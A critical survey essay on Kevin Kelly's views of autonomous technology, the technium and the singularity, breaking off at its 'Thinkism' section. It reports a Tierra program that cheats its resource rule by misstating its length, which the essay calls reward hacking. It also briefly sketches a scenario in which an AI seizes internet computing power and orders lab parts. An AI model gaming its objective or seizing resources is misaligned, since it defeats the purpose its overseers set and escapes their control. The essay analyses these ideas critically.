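# Kevin Kelly on autonomous technology and superintelligence, 1994 to 2017

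## Out of Control (1994): machines that are grown and not fully controlled

Kevin Kelly (born 1952) is an American writer on technology and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, a magazine about computers and the culture around them. According to his online *Biography*, Kelly left the University of Rhode Island after one year and spent most of the 1970s as a photographer in Asia. From 1984 to 1990 he edited the *Whole Earth Review*, a small subscriber-supported journal that was early to cover virtual reality, internet culture and artificial life. He worked at *Wired* from 1992 to 1999.

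Kelly has argued that technology evolves like a living thing and partly escapes its makers' control. He has also argued that a machine intelligence far above the human level is a myth. *General intelligence* is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, and an artificial intelligence (AI) that has it at human level is called an AGI. *Superintelligence*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard in 2014, means an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in practically all areas that matter. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that one might arise through an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI able to design better AIs sets off rapid, repeated improvement. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in 2005, popularised the word *singularity* for the predicted point at which such improvement makes the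 future impossible to foresee.

Kelly attacked these ideas later. In his first book, *Out of Control* (1994), he covers the other position and welcomes machines that their makers do not fully control.

### From clockwork to vivisystems

Kelly wrote the opening chapter inside a sealed glass module at Biosphere 2, an enclosed artificial ecology in Arizona. Plants, microbes, fans and pipes recycled his air and water. Neither the plants nor the machinery alone could have kept him alive. He treats the module as a small model of where technology is going.

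Kelly argues that people have built telephone networks, economies and software too complex for anyone to design or manage from the top down, and so "we must turn to the world of the born". Builders can do this because the principles by which organisms work can also be applied to machines. According to chapter 1, engineers had already given machines self-replication, self-governance, limited self-repair, mild evolution and partial learning by 1994. Breeders and genetic engineers also redesign living things, so Kelly considers the carrot as much a human invention as the steam engine. He calls any complex, lifelike system, born or made, a *vivisystem*, including a hive, an economy or a computer network.

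Finally, Kelly argues that a machine built on living principles adapts and evolves, so people can no longer fully control it. At the end of the chapter he accepts this loss of control without regret and calls it "a great bargain".

Kelly is right that adaptability conflicts with full control, because a system that can cope with conditions its designer did not foresee must sometimes do things its designer did not specify. But he claims much more when he writes that "no logic except bio-logic can assemble a thinking device", or any workable system of great size. The jumbo jet, which he discusses at length later in the book, is a counterexample, because it is a workable system of great size that engineers built without growing it.

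### How a swarm decides

In chapter 2 of *Out of Control*, Kelly describes two extreme ways to organise many parts. One is like a clock, where each step causes the next. The other is like a swarm, where thousands of parts act at once without central control, each following its own rules and responding to its neighbours. He grants that every real system mixes the two.

Kelly keeps bees, and his model case is a swarm that has left its hive and needs a new home. The queen goes with the swarm but doesn't choose the site. A handful of scouts inspect hollow trees and wall cavities, then return to the resting cluster and dance on its surface, more vigorously for better sites. Other bees visit the sites with the liveliest dancers and, if they agree, join the dance when they return. The added dancers prompt more bees to visit and join the dance, until most of the swarm favors one site and the swarm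 flies there. Apart from the scouts, hardly any bee has seen more than one site, so the swarm compares the sites collectively.

Kelly is too quick to call this the true nature of democracy and of all distributed governance. Snowballing support alone would send the swarm to whichever site took an early lead. The bees choose well because they dance more vigorously for better sites, and natural selection has refined that link over a very long time. Among voters and investors, there is no guarantee that better options get more enthusiastic support.

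His own list of what swarms are good and bad at is more careful. The advantages are these:

- **Adaptable.** A swarm can adjust to new conditions, because the whole persists while parts die or change.
- **Evolvable.** Only a system of many parts can shift adaptation from one part to another over time, as from bodies to genes.
- **Resilient.** Small failures disappear among the many spare parts.
- **Boundless.** Growth feeds further growth, as wealth creates more wealth.
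- **Novel.** Small causes can have large effects, and individual oddities survive long enough to become useful.

Against them he sets five "apparent disadvantages":

- **Nonoptimal.** Swarms waste effort. A frog lays thousands of eggs for a couple of surviving young.
- **Noncontrollable.** Nobody is in charge. An outsider can only steer as a shepherd does, by pushing at a few crucial points.
- **Nonpredictable.** New behaviour is fun in a video game and a national emergency in air traffic control.
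- **Nonunderstandable.** Causes run in circles, so nobody can trace an event back to its trigger.
- **Nonimmediate.** A complex swarm needs time to settle and does not start at the flick of a switch.

Kelly's rule of thumb is to use "clockware" for jobs that demand supreme control and "swarmware" for those that demand supreme adaptability. He expects most jobs to need a hybrid. He bets that builders of autonomous robots will give up some adaptability to keep the robots from going off on their own. The list is more cautious than much of what he wrote afterwards, including his claim that people can simply reprogram an AI that misbehaves.

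### Tierra: evolution inside a computer

The best evidence in the book comes from Tom Ray, a tropical ecologist who wanted to study evolution itself and not just its products. Around 1990 Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer running inside a real one. He gave it a single 80-instruction program that only found an empty block of memory and copied itself there. He made the copying imperfect, so bits occasionally flipped. He also wrote a routine, the "Reaper", that deleted the oldest and most defective programs. Computer scientists had told him that random changes to code would only break it.

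Most changes probably did, and the Reaper removed the results, but a few worked. A 79-instruction version soon outbred the original, since shorter programs needed less processor time to copy themselves. Then a 45-instruction parasite appeared, which Ray had not written. It lacked part of the code it needed to reproduce and ran the missing part in a neighbouring 80. When the 45s grew too numerous, they ran short of hosts and declined, and the two populations rose and fell like foxes and rabbits. Ray then filled the memory with 79s, which were immune. A new 51-instruction parasite appeared, with seven instructions in place of one of the old parasite's. Longer runs produced parasites of parasites.

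Ray had hoped that evolution might trim his 80-instruction program to about 75. Kelly writes in chapter 15 that after one overnight run, Ray found a program that copied itself unaided in 22 instructions. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who tried to match it by hand could only get down to 31. The University of Delaware's *Messenger* (1992) reported that the 22-instruction program reproduced almost six times as fast as its ancestor, and that the largest program to appear had more than 23,000 instructions.

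Two further results bear directly on control. To remove the bias towards small programs, Ray changed the rules so that processor time rose with a program's length. About 11 billion cycles into a run of 15 billion, a 36-instruction program evolved that measured its own length correctly, then doubled the figure by shifting its binary digits one place to the left. Tierra gave it the processor time due to a 72-instruction program, and the trick spread. AI researchers now use the term reward hacking for cases like this, where a system satisfies the rule as written but defeats its purpose. In another experiment, Ray switched mutation off. Evolution continued because the Reaper sometimes killed a host while a parasite was halfway through using it, and the offspring mixed code from both.

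Ray designed the ancestor, the copying errors, the Reaper and the rules for sharing processor time, but he neither designed nor predicted the parasites, the immunity, the 22-instruction program or the cheating 36-instruction program. That is an achievement, and it proves the sceptics about random code wrong.

Tierra is also a strange example of things getting out of control, because no program could run outside the simulated machine, and Ray could stop the run or change its laws whenever he liked, and did. When he imagined commercial uses, he wanted engineers to evolve software in back rooms and "neuter" it before any customer touched it. He gave up control over what the programs became but kept nearly all control over their environment. Kelly tends not to distinguish between these two kinds of control. His most hopeful question was whether such programs would develop something like multicellular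 life if left alone, but he could only guess at the answer because Ray had never let Tierra run for months.

### Brooks's robots and the Soviet economy

Kelly saw a physical example of the same lesson in the work of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT. Brooks's Genghis, a six-legged robot the size of a football, had 12 motors, 21 sensors and no central brain. A small processor at each leg ran a few reflexes. A raised leg would swing forward and come down, and its swing made the other legs push back a little. These interactions between the legs produced walking. When one leg was disabled, the other five settled into a new gait. To make Genghis climb over phone books, Brooks left the walking routine alone and added a layer above it, in which signals from a pair of whiskers could suppress a motor's action. Chapter 3 of *Out of Control* turns this into a general recipe of getting something simple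 to work flawlessly, never altering it, and stacking the next layer on top.

*Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (Brooks and Flynn, 1989) similarly proposed exploring the solar system with large numbers of simple robots weighing one or two kilograms, instead of a few expensive machines whose failure would be a catastrophe. This is a sensible engineering argument about cost and risk.

Kelly takes the idea much further. The Soviet Union collapsed, he writes, because "any central-controlled complexity is unstable and inflexible", and institutions, corporations, factories and economies will fail to thrive if their designers build them around a central command. A walking robot is too little evidence for such a broad claim. Genghis's design doesn't explain why Soviet planning failed, and plenty of companies with strong headquarters have thrived. Even the robots only partly fit the claim. Brooks needed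 a central sequence to set the order in which the legs lifted, and his higher layers could overrule his lower ones, which is a kind of hierarchy.

### Nine laws and a shared cockpit

The final chapter condenses the book into "The Nine Laws of God", Kelly's rules for making something from nothing. In plain words:

1. Spread the life or intelligence of a system over many small parts.
2. Let order come from local actions at the bottom, since a central authority cannot keep up with rapid change.
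3. Reinforce what succeeds, so that success breeds more of it.
4. Begin with a simple system that works and add to it piece by piece.
5. Protect variety, above all at the edges, where most innovations start.
6. Treat error as a necessary part of creation.
7. Settle for "good enough" on many goals instead of the best on one.
8. Keep the system between rigidity and chaos.
9. Let the rules of change themselves change.

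In chapter 16, Kelly argues that builders who follow these rules still have some control. He sees control as a spectrum and admits that "out of control" is "a great exaggeration". He says people will influence their lifelike machines without dominating them, as parents influence children and shepherds drive sheep. English has no exact word for this relationship, so he tries "manage", finds it a little too strong, and settles on "co-control".

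Kelly's main example is the airliner. Engineers first built autopilots for pilots to supervise, but found that people are terrible at passive monitoring. They get bored, miss details and are unprepared when an emergency comes. The Airbus A320, introduced in 1988, reversed the roles. Its computer supervises the pilot and prevents the plane from banking beyond 67 degrees or pitching beyond 30, and Kelly reports that pilots had no way to override it. He also reports that in 1989 British Airways pilots flying Boeing 747s had to override the computer six times when it mistakenly cut power.

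Kelly saw early the trouble with relying on humans as passive monitors. But the A320's limits are fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance, which makes them clockware in Kelly's terms. The example therefore shows people sharing control with an ordinary machine, not that lifelike design forces them to. The 747 incidents are a good argument for keeping an override.

Elsewhere Kelly went well beyond co-control. In a passage kept in Elon University's database of predictions, he expects a "global mind" to emerge from computers, telephones and human brains together. He wrote that humans would be unable to control or understand its thoughts and actions, because no part of a mind can understand the whole. The prediction is striking because he later called superhuman AI a myth. It also foreshadows his next book on the subject, which treats all technology as one system, the technium.

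### Mitchell's review, and what small simulations can show

Admirers treated *Out of Control* as a manual. Howard Rheingold, in a review, called it a "conceptual toolkit for creating creation". Melanie Mitchell (1995) reviewed it much more critically for *Technology Review*, although she believed strongly that biologically inspired methods were the future of computing. She directed the Adaptive Computation Program at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems.

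Mitchell liked the reporting and found Kelly's excitement contagious, though it sometimes came at the expense of accuracy. She objected to the philosophy, in which Kelly repeatedly asserts that swarms follow a different logic and kind of causality from other things. Mitchell thought the causality in a swarm was ordinary and merely hard to analyse. She argued that Kelly treated networks as a power beyond understanding and so left out the goal of science, which is to find the mechanisms. She also worried about the near-religious faith in evolution as the saviour of AI. Early promises of thinking machines within ten years had already led to disappointment and dismissal, and she judged the new methods "promising but not proven". She considered the Nine Laws nice observations, but described them as the laws of "a rather vague god".

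Mitchell is right about the logic, as Tierra shows. The 51-instruction parasite surprised Ray, but he could understand it by examining its code and finding the seven instructions that made it work.

Results like Ray's give limited support to claims about economies and civilisations. They show that copying, error and death are enough to produce parasites and defences in a medium made of code, with no designer intending either. This is evidence against the view that unplanned order is impossible. But Kelly also writes that in times of rapid change "only a mob can steer", which requires showing that planned order fails. He would have to compare planned and unplanned systems facing the same task, and he offers no such comparison. The analogy with economies is also weak because their members, unlike Tierra's programs, can look ahead, form organisations with bosses, and pass laws to change the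 rules they live under.

Another weakness of the Nine Laws is that they are hard to disprove. Kelly does not say how much disequilibrium is enough or how many errors a builder should honour, so a reader can always credit a success to the laws and blame a failure on applying them badly.

In *Still Out of Control* (2026), a retrospective, Kelly regrets the book's title, which he thinks sounds too negative, but finds nothing else to retract except typos. He says the nine principles "really do work" and offers Wikipedia as an example of bottom-up success. But he concedes that the field still has no working measure of complexity and no decent theory of why such systems endure and grow, and anyone testing the principles would need both.

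Kelly calls neural networks, the technology behind current AI, the prime example of everything he described in 1994. The claim is fair in that a network stores what it has learned across a vast number of simple connections, nobody writes its rules by hand, and its builders struggle to explain its outputs, much as one would expect from his list of disadvantages. But engineers train the network by choosing the data, computing a single figure for its error, and adjusting all the connections to reduce that figure. This is optimisation towards a target set from above, which builders should avoid under his seventh law. The biggest success Kelly can point to is therefore a hybrid of clock and swarm, as he had written in his second chapter that most useful machines would be.

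## What Technology Wants (2010): technology as a system with its own direction

In 1994 Kelly wrote about particular vivisystems, such as hives and robots. In *What Technology Wants* (2010) he treats all of technology as a single vivisystem, which he calls the *technium*. It includes tools, machines, software, law, art and social institutions, all interconnected, and it helps to produce more of itself. Kelly drafted much of the book publicly on a blog also called The Technium.

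### How technology can "want" something

Kelly uses "want" in the title to mean a built-in tendency, much as a gardener might say that a plant wants light. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, one of the blog drafts, he writes that such patterns "have nothing to do with consciousness or awareness" and compares them to the spiral in draining water. He thinks the technium tends towards more complexity, specialisation, sentience and choice.

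Kelly also calls the technium partly autonomous, and The Technium's *Ratcheting Up Autonomy* gives four reasons. The first is momentum. The United States settled its electrical voltages and frequencies around 1900 and has kept them because so much equipment depends on them. The second is that technologies create needs for other technologies. Textile machinery raised demand for coal and steam engines, the engines needed iron, making iron took more coal, and moving all of it required railways. The third is that engineers deliberately build autonomy into some machines, such as missiles that steer themselves. Kelly gives most weight to the fourth, self-organisation, in which stable arrangements that nobody planned form once a web of parts is complex enough.

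Kelly explains why such arrangements last with a fable by the economist Herbert Simon. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts. One adds a part at a time, and his unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever the phone rings. The other builds stable groups of ten, so he loses very little work when interrupted. Simon estimated that the first would need about 4,000 times as long per watch, assuming a 1% chance of interruption at each step. (Kelly's post gives the chance as 10%, at which the first watchmaker would practically never finish.) Progress built from stable modules therefore rarely slips back far.

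These mechanisms are real, but momentum and modules explain why technology is hard to reverse, not where it is going. Mains electricity, for example, runs at 60 cycles per second in America and 50 in Europe, and both standards are now hard to change, although either frequency would have worked. Kelly's evidence for self-organisation includes a computer model in which the economist Brian Arthur combined simple logic elements at random and repeatedly produced complex circuits, but Arthur had specified which functions would count as useful. Kelly therefore needs historical evidence to show that technology has a direction of its own.

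### Trends, continents and simultaneous inventors

Kelly argues that inventions come in a more or less fixed order. He admits that proving this would require running history twice, so he offers three kinds of evidence instead.

First, some trends are very steady. The best known is Moore's law, by which computer chips have halved in size and cost every 18 to 24 months. Gordon Moore called it a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the industry published a road map specifying what every supplier should deliver and when. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* argues persuasively that belief alone doesn't explain the trend. Magnetic storage began to improve exponentially in 1956, long before anyone had named a law for it, and Kurzweil traced a similar curve in the cost of calculation back to 1900, through five different technologies. Kelly adds that if belief were enough, solar panels and batteries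 would have followed the same kind of curve because investors believed they would, but they had not.

Later events have weakened that comparison. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s, halving about every three years, after Germany subsidised demand and China built factories on a huge scale. Lithium-ion battery prices fell similarly. Kelly also says that these trends don't waver when people try to shift them, but his own post describes people shifting one. IBM set the rate of improvement in hard disks at about 25% a year until competitors began to overtake it. IBM then ordered 60%, and by the late 1990s the rate was above 100%.

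Physics seems to explain part of the trend. Carver Mead, the engineer who named Moore's law, calculated that a chip's efficiency rises with the cube of the reduction in scale, which gives anyone who can shrink components a strong reason to do so. How fast the components shrink depends on money and competition. The reward also does not last forever, and in *The End of Moore's Law* Brooks declares the trend over after fifty years.

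Kelly's second kind of evidence comes from continents that had little contact before about the year 1000. Hunters in the Amazon and in Borneo both invented the blowgun, with padded, poisoned darts and the same odd stance for shooting. By the count Kelly cites, people invented agriculture six separate times. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in three regions of the Old World and Australia, 22 of which also arose in the Americas. Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93 across the three regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 means an identical order.

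A sceptic could rightly answer that we would expect high figures here even if the order of inventions could have varied a lot. The list contains only inventions that several regions made, so it leaves out cases like the wheel, which Native Americans put on toys but never on carts. As Kelly grants, many steps can come in only one order, since nobody can make an axe before mastering blades. The list also covers so much time, from stone flakes and fire to sewing and figurines, that neighbouring items could often swap places without much effect on the correlation. Kelly's best answer is that some of the order has no obvious cause, and he gives the example that metalwork always follows pottery. But people at Çayönü, in what is now Turkey, hammered native copper into beads and tools before anyone there made pots.

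Kelly relies most on the third kind, simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone on 14 February 1876. Historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American scientists whether someone else had ever anticipated their research. By Kelly's account, 46% said once or twice and 16% said three times or more.

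Kelly's cleanest case comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept nuclear researchers apart. The physicist and historian Spencer Weart found that six teams had separately worked out the four-factor formula, one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union and three in the United States. The formula multiplies four quantities:

- the number of neutrons released for each one the fuel absorbs;
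- the share of absorbed neutrons that goes to the fuel and not to other material;
- the chance that a neutron slows down without getting captured on the way;
- a small bonus for fissions that fast neutrons cause.

The product is the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If it exceeds one, a large enough pile can sustain a chain reaction. The formula applies to reactors that use slowed neutrons, though Kelly calls it a formula for a bomb. Six discoveries in a few years is impressive, but the teams had all read the same published work on fission from 1939. The case therefore shows that a next step can be close to certain once the earlier steps are public, but it can't show that the whole sequence was.

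### The inevitable kind and the open details

Weart also found that the six versions differed in notation, assumptions and emphasis. Four teams treated the formula as theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those two went on to make a bomb.

Kelly concludes from cases like this that a *kind* of invention is inevitable once the supporting technologies exist, but its particular form depends on personality, money, culture and luck. He considers the electric light bulb inevitable, for example, but not its filament of carbonised bamboo. The inventor Danny Hillis described to him how a general idea narrows to a particular form. Tens of thousands of people may think of an invention, perhaps a tenth of them see how to do it, a tenth of those work out the practical details, a tenth of those get it to run for long, and usually only one gets it adopted.

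This is a sensible view, and much milder than the word "inevitable" suggests. Kelly says that the particulars are "often more important to us than the inexorable". But he gives no rule for where the kind stops and the details start. The inevitable thing could be the incandescent bulb, electric light, or just better light at night, and almost any invention counts as inevitable if it is described loosely enough.

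### The Poisson test

Kelly's statistical argument rests on work by the psychologist Dean Simonton. According to Kelly, Simonton pooled several lists of simultaneous discoveries into 1,546 cases and counted how many discoveries had two independent finders, how many had three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when rare events occur at random among many possibilities. Kelly concludes that luck largely determines who discovers what, so individual discoverers are replaceable and the discoveries would have been made without them.

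Only the first half of that follows. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, had earlier pictured 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Each apple gets one hand on average, but chance spreads the hands unevenly: about 368 apples get exactly one, 184 get two, 61 get three, 19 get more, and 368 get none. In general, if ideas have a mean of *m* discoverers each, the share that nobody finds is *e*^(−*m*), which is 37% when *m* is 1. A Poisson pattern alone therefore isn't enough to show whether discovery is inevitable, because the share of ideas nobody finds depends on the mean.

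Historical lists of multiple discoveries suggest that the average number of discoverers per idea is low. In a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, the ratio of triples to pairs is *m*/3, so if each idea had five discoverers on average, triples would outnumber pairs by five to three. The sociologist Robert Merton's list of 264 multiple discoveries had 179 pairs and only 51 triples, which implies a mean of about 0.85 and a share of unfound ideas above 40%. Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, likewise reports a probability of "over one third" that nobody finds a given idea, which corresponds to a mean below 1.1.

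Kelly uses Simonton's curve but omits Simonton's interpretation of it, which is close to the opposite of Kelly's. In 1978 Simonton wrote that technical and scientific advance is "to a large measure indeterminate", and that luck plays so large a part that social determinism does no better than the theory of great genius. A year later he tested chance, genius and the spirit of the age as explanations against data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and chance did best.

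Kelly could reply that 37% is a rough extrapolation. Nobody can observe the ideas that no one had, and when Simonton simulated discovery in 1986, models that produced the same pattern of multiples disagreed about how many ideas went unfound. Kelly also stresses that many multiples go unrecorded because scientists drop work when they learn that a rival is ahead. This helps him less than he thinks, because if the missing cases are mostly pairs, as Simonton suspected, the true ratio of triples to pairs is even lower, and so is the mean.

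A better answer is that later searches can find ideas the first one missed. If a second search is as thorough as the first, the share of ideas still unfound drops from 37% to under 14%. Kelly's example is Gregor Mendel. Biologists ignored his laws of heredity for 35 years, until three of them rediscovered the laws within a few years of each other.

The economist Matt Clancy collects several estimates of how often scientists duplicate each other's work in *How common is independent discovery?*. In structural biology, more than one team worked on 2.9% of proteins. In Hagstrom's survey, 1.2% of scientists said that someone had already anticipated their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. (Clancy gives Hagstrom's sample as 1,947, larger than Kelly's figure.) These low rates are compatible with the high numbers Kelly quotes, because a scientist with 40 projects,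 each carrying a 2.5% risk, has a 64% chance of being anticipated at least once. But Kelly's numbers cover whole careers, while inevitability depends on whether someone else would find a particular idea. Clancy calculates that if a rival's chance of publishing a given idea stays at 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years.

He warns that this treats all ideas alike, but important problems attract crowds. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) identifies many simultaneous discoveries among papers that won Nobel Prizes. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched over 40 million articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work. They agree with Merton that breakthroughs grow out of their historical context, but find a long tail that the simple Poisson model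 doesn't fit. An uneven spread of searchers would produce such a tail. It also leaves a larger share of ideas unfound for any given average, because the extra searchers pile up on ideas that someone would have found anyway.

A fair reader might think Kelly is right about the telephone and the light bulb but wrong about invention in general. Inventions with large, obvious rewards and many people pursuing them were probably coming within a decade or two. But judging by the numbers he cites, many smaller ideas never arrive, and some of those may have mattered a good deal.

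### What Kelly accepts from the Unabomber

Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs, and threatened more bombings to get his 35,000-word manifesto published. Kelly condemns the murders and calls the hatred behind them insane, but in The Technium's *The Unabomber Was Right* he agrees with much of Kaczynski's analysis. Both men see technology as a single system that seeks resources for its own growth and pushes people to adapt to it. Both also think that technologies which start out optional often stop being so. Cars, for example, were optional until towns grew up around them.

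Kaczynski also predicted that people would hand over decisions to machines a little at a time, because machine-made decisions gave better results, until society could not switch the machines off without destroying itself. Kelly finds this "hard to argue against". He writes that autopilots already fly complex aircraft and algorithms run power grids, and that for services like these "turning off the switch is not an option".

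Kelly's disagreement with Kaczynski is about freedom. Kaczynski held that technology takes freedom away and that people must therefore destroy the whole system. Kelly replies that each new technology closes some options but opens more, and that people can see this for themselves. He cites the billions who have left villages for cities, knowing what they gave up. He also argues that Kaczynski was free to do very few things in his Montana cabin, which had no electricity or running water, and that Kaczynski's followers have no attractive picture of life after the collapse.

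Kelly is right to take the migrants' judgement seriously as evidence that many people prefer what cities offer, but their choice does little to show that everyone has agreed to the system as a whole. Kaczynski tried to opt out, and in 1983 he found a new road through the remote plateau where he went to be alone. Since Kelly has just granted that much technology is hard to refuse, he can't treat our continued use of it as proof that we have weighed it up and approved. When he says a primitive future will never happen because "nothing has ever been created without being imagined first", he also overlooks his own earlier book about things that nobody imagined first.

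### The bet with Kirkpatrick Sale

Kirkpatrick Sale, a writer who admired the Luddites, also expected civilisation to collapse, but he did not resort to bombing. In 1995 Kelly interviewed him for *Wired* and bet him $1,000 that civilisation would not have collapsed by 2020. Sale predicted that a currency collapse, war between rich and poor, and large-scale environmental ruin would arrive together. They chose William Patrick, an editor who had worked with both of them, to decide the bet.

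Steven Levy reported the outcome of the bet in *Wired* in January 2021. Patrick ruled for Kelly, but only narrowly. The economic collapse had plainly not happened, so Sale's forecast that all three would happen was wrong, though Patrick saw much in the state of the environment that favoured Sale. Sale did not accept the verdict.

Kelly deserved to win. But the result hardly touches Kaczynski, who feared that the system would survive unless someone wrecked it.

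### Why Kelly would redirect technologies and not ban them

Kelly has little faith in prohibition because he thinks the main inventions are coming anyway. The Technium gives the gun as an example. Henry VIII of England outlawed firearms for anyone earning less than £100 a year, and Henry IV of France tried to keep gunpowder in royal hands, but neither could enforce the rule. Japan is the famous exception, because its rulers centralised gun-making and, by Kelly's account, got rid of the weapon for two centuries. The historian David Howell has weakened this exception by showing that Japanese villagers of the period kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from animals.

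In the book Kelly treats most bans as postponements. He wants societies to try a technology early, keep testing it for as long as they use it, rank its risks against those of the alternatives, repair harm quickly, and look for a better use for a technology that does badly in its first one. His example is DDT, which was an ecological disaster when sprayed over cotton fields but protects people from malaria when sprayed in small amounts on the inside walls of houses.

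Constant testing is good advice, since nobody can foresee every use of a new tool. The case against bans is weaker. Governments phased out nearly all production of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, under a 1987 treaty. Kelly can explain this because industry had substitutes, and he says only that societies rarely give up a technology without a superior replacement. The 1972 convention against biological weapons is harder for him to explain. The Soviet Union cheated on it for years, but most states have not developed such weapons. Perhaps this ban too is a postponement, but a delay of fifty years is still worth having, especially for a weapon whose harm nobody can repair.

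### Who is missing from the technium

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about technology, reviewed the book harshly in *The New Republic* in 2011. He objected mainly on political grounds, arguing that treating technology as a continuation of nature with its own tendencies makes decisions by companies and governments look like natural events, so it becomes harder to ask who made them and who gains.

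Kelly's best answer to Morozov is his distinction between kinds and details. He does discuss state decisions in *Progression of the Inevitable*. Researchers in Paris invented the transistor independently, about two months after Bell Labs, but France put its science money into nuclear power while the United States modernised its telephones and built a semiconductor industry. Kelly says plainly that such choices matter. Morozov's point still holds, because Kelly's theory treats most of politics as detail, including ownership, regulation and military use. The theory can explain why electric grids were coming, but very little about who would pay for them or who would go without.

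The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had made a more specific objection twenty years earlier in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. He argued that missiles became more accurate because engineers, laboratories, armed services and politicians wanted accuracy for different reasons, and fought and bargained until it was funded, rather than through a natural course of technical progress. Kelly could cite the similar missiles that rival states ended up with, but those states were watching each other and preparing for the same war, so the similarity is weak evidence of how technology would develop without such pressures.

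The same goes for the six nuclear teams. Governments at war, or afraid of war, paid most of the people who worked on the problem. In the terms of the Poisson test, states and firms help to set the mean because they decide how many people work on which inventions. An invention that looks inevitable when six teams are funded may be unlikely when none are.

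## Essays against the singularity, 2006 to 2014: growth, experiments and correction

While working on *What Technology Wants*, Kelly used his blog to argue against the singularity. He accepted that technology was speeding up, and in 2008 he thought a machine smarter than people might well exist before 2045, but he doubted that everything would then change at once.

### Why the steep part is always now

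Kelly's essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* first appeared on The Technium in 2006. He reposted it twenty years later because he thinks people still fall for the same illusion. The essay argues against Kurzweil, whose charts of exponential growth pointed to a singularity in about 2040. An exponential curve seems to rise slowly for a long time and then shoot upwards, and people mistake the bend for an event. Kelly argues that the position of the bend depends on who draws the chart.

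Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every ten years. After 100 years it stands at 1,024. It was 512 ten years earlier and 128 thirty years earlier, so on a chart that ends in year 100 the last three decades look like a cliff and everything before them looks flat. If the chart continues to year 200, the quantity reaches 1,048,576. The old cliff is now invisible, at a thousandth of the height, and an identical one fills the last three decades. Kelly writes that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. (Franklin died in 1790, but anyone alive would have done.)

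The mathematics is correct, but it does not fully support Kelly's conclusion. An infection that doubles every week has no special point on its curve either, yet the local hospital still runs out of beds in a particular week. Similarly, AI could improve at a steady exponential rate and still pass human ability in a particular year, and Kurzweil was trying to estimate that year.

Kelly's partial answer is that nobody can see such a transition from inside. He imagines cavemen round a fire, one of whom excitedly announces that they are all talking, and Kelly says this scene could never have happened. His 2008 essay ends similarly, by predicting that people will wonder why the singularity never came and then realise that it already had. This argument is hard to dispute, but only because no course of events could count as evidence against it.

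### When the doublings speed up

Growth does have a fixed end date if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the second 5 and the third 2.5, the total never exceeds 20 years, however many doublings follow.

| Level | Time needed if every doubling takes 10 years | Time needed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 10 years |
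| 4 | 20 years | 15 years |
| 8 | 30 years | 17.5 years |
| 16 | 40 years | 18.75 years |
| 1,024 | 100 years | 19.98 years |
| 1,048,576 | 200 years | 10 minutes short of 20 years |

At the end of each doubling in the right-hand column, the level after *t* years is 20/(20 − *t*), which has no finite value at *t* = 20. Redrawing the chart can't change that date. The speed of growth here is proportional to the square of the level, so doubling the level quadruples the speed, whereas in exponential growth it would only double the speed.

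The most dramatic form of the intelligence explosion assumes this second kind of growth. If AIs design their own successors, and designers who are twice as capable work twice as fast, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kelly describes this loop and credits it to Vinge, but his argument against it is about steady doublings and so doesn't apply.

The chart "Countdown to Singularity", which Kelly reproduces as an example of exponential growth, shows a faster-than-exponential pattern. It plots the gap between each major event and the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. The points follow a straight line whose slope means that the gaps shrink in proportion to the time left before the present. Kelly still has good reason to distrust the chart, because its time axis counts back from whenever somebody draws it, and people list recent events in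 finer detail than old ones.

No real process reaches infinity, so the pattern must break by the 20-year date. How far ability grows before that depends on whether improvements become harder to find. If each doubling of ability takes twice as much design work as the last, the better designers keep pace and growth is exponential. If it takes three times as much, growth slows.

In the same essay, Kelly raises a related doubt that is better than his argument about curves. A chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant but can't build a mind smarter than itself. Some minds might be able to copy themselves but not improve on themselves. An intelligence explosion needs a mind that can build a smarter one, which can then do the same, and Kelly says we only assume human minds are of this kind.

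METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced a little evidence on this by studying how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the speedup may be a factor of two. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A twofold speedup would mean that AI has started helping to improve AI, with people still involved, but it would not show whether the next doubling will take less work or more.

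### Thinkism

In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), Kelly supposes that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" would happen the next day. He was responding to a scenario in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding a few hours later, and then emails rush orders to laboratories. Two days later, it has the parts for a device that can build advanced nanotechnology. The scenario rests on what Kelly calls *thinkism*, the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back.

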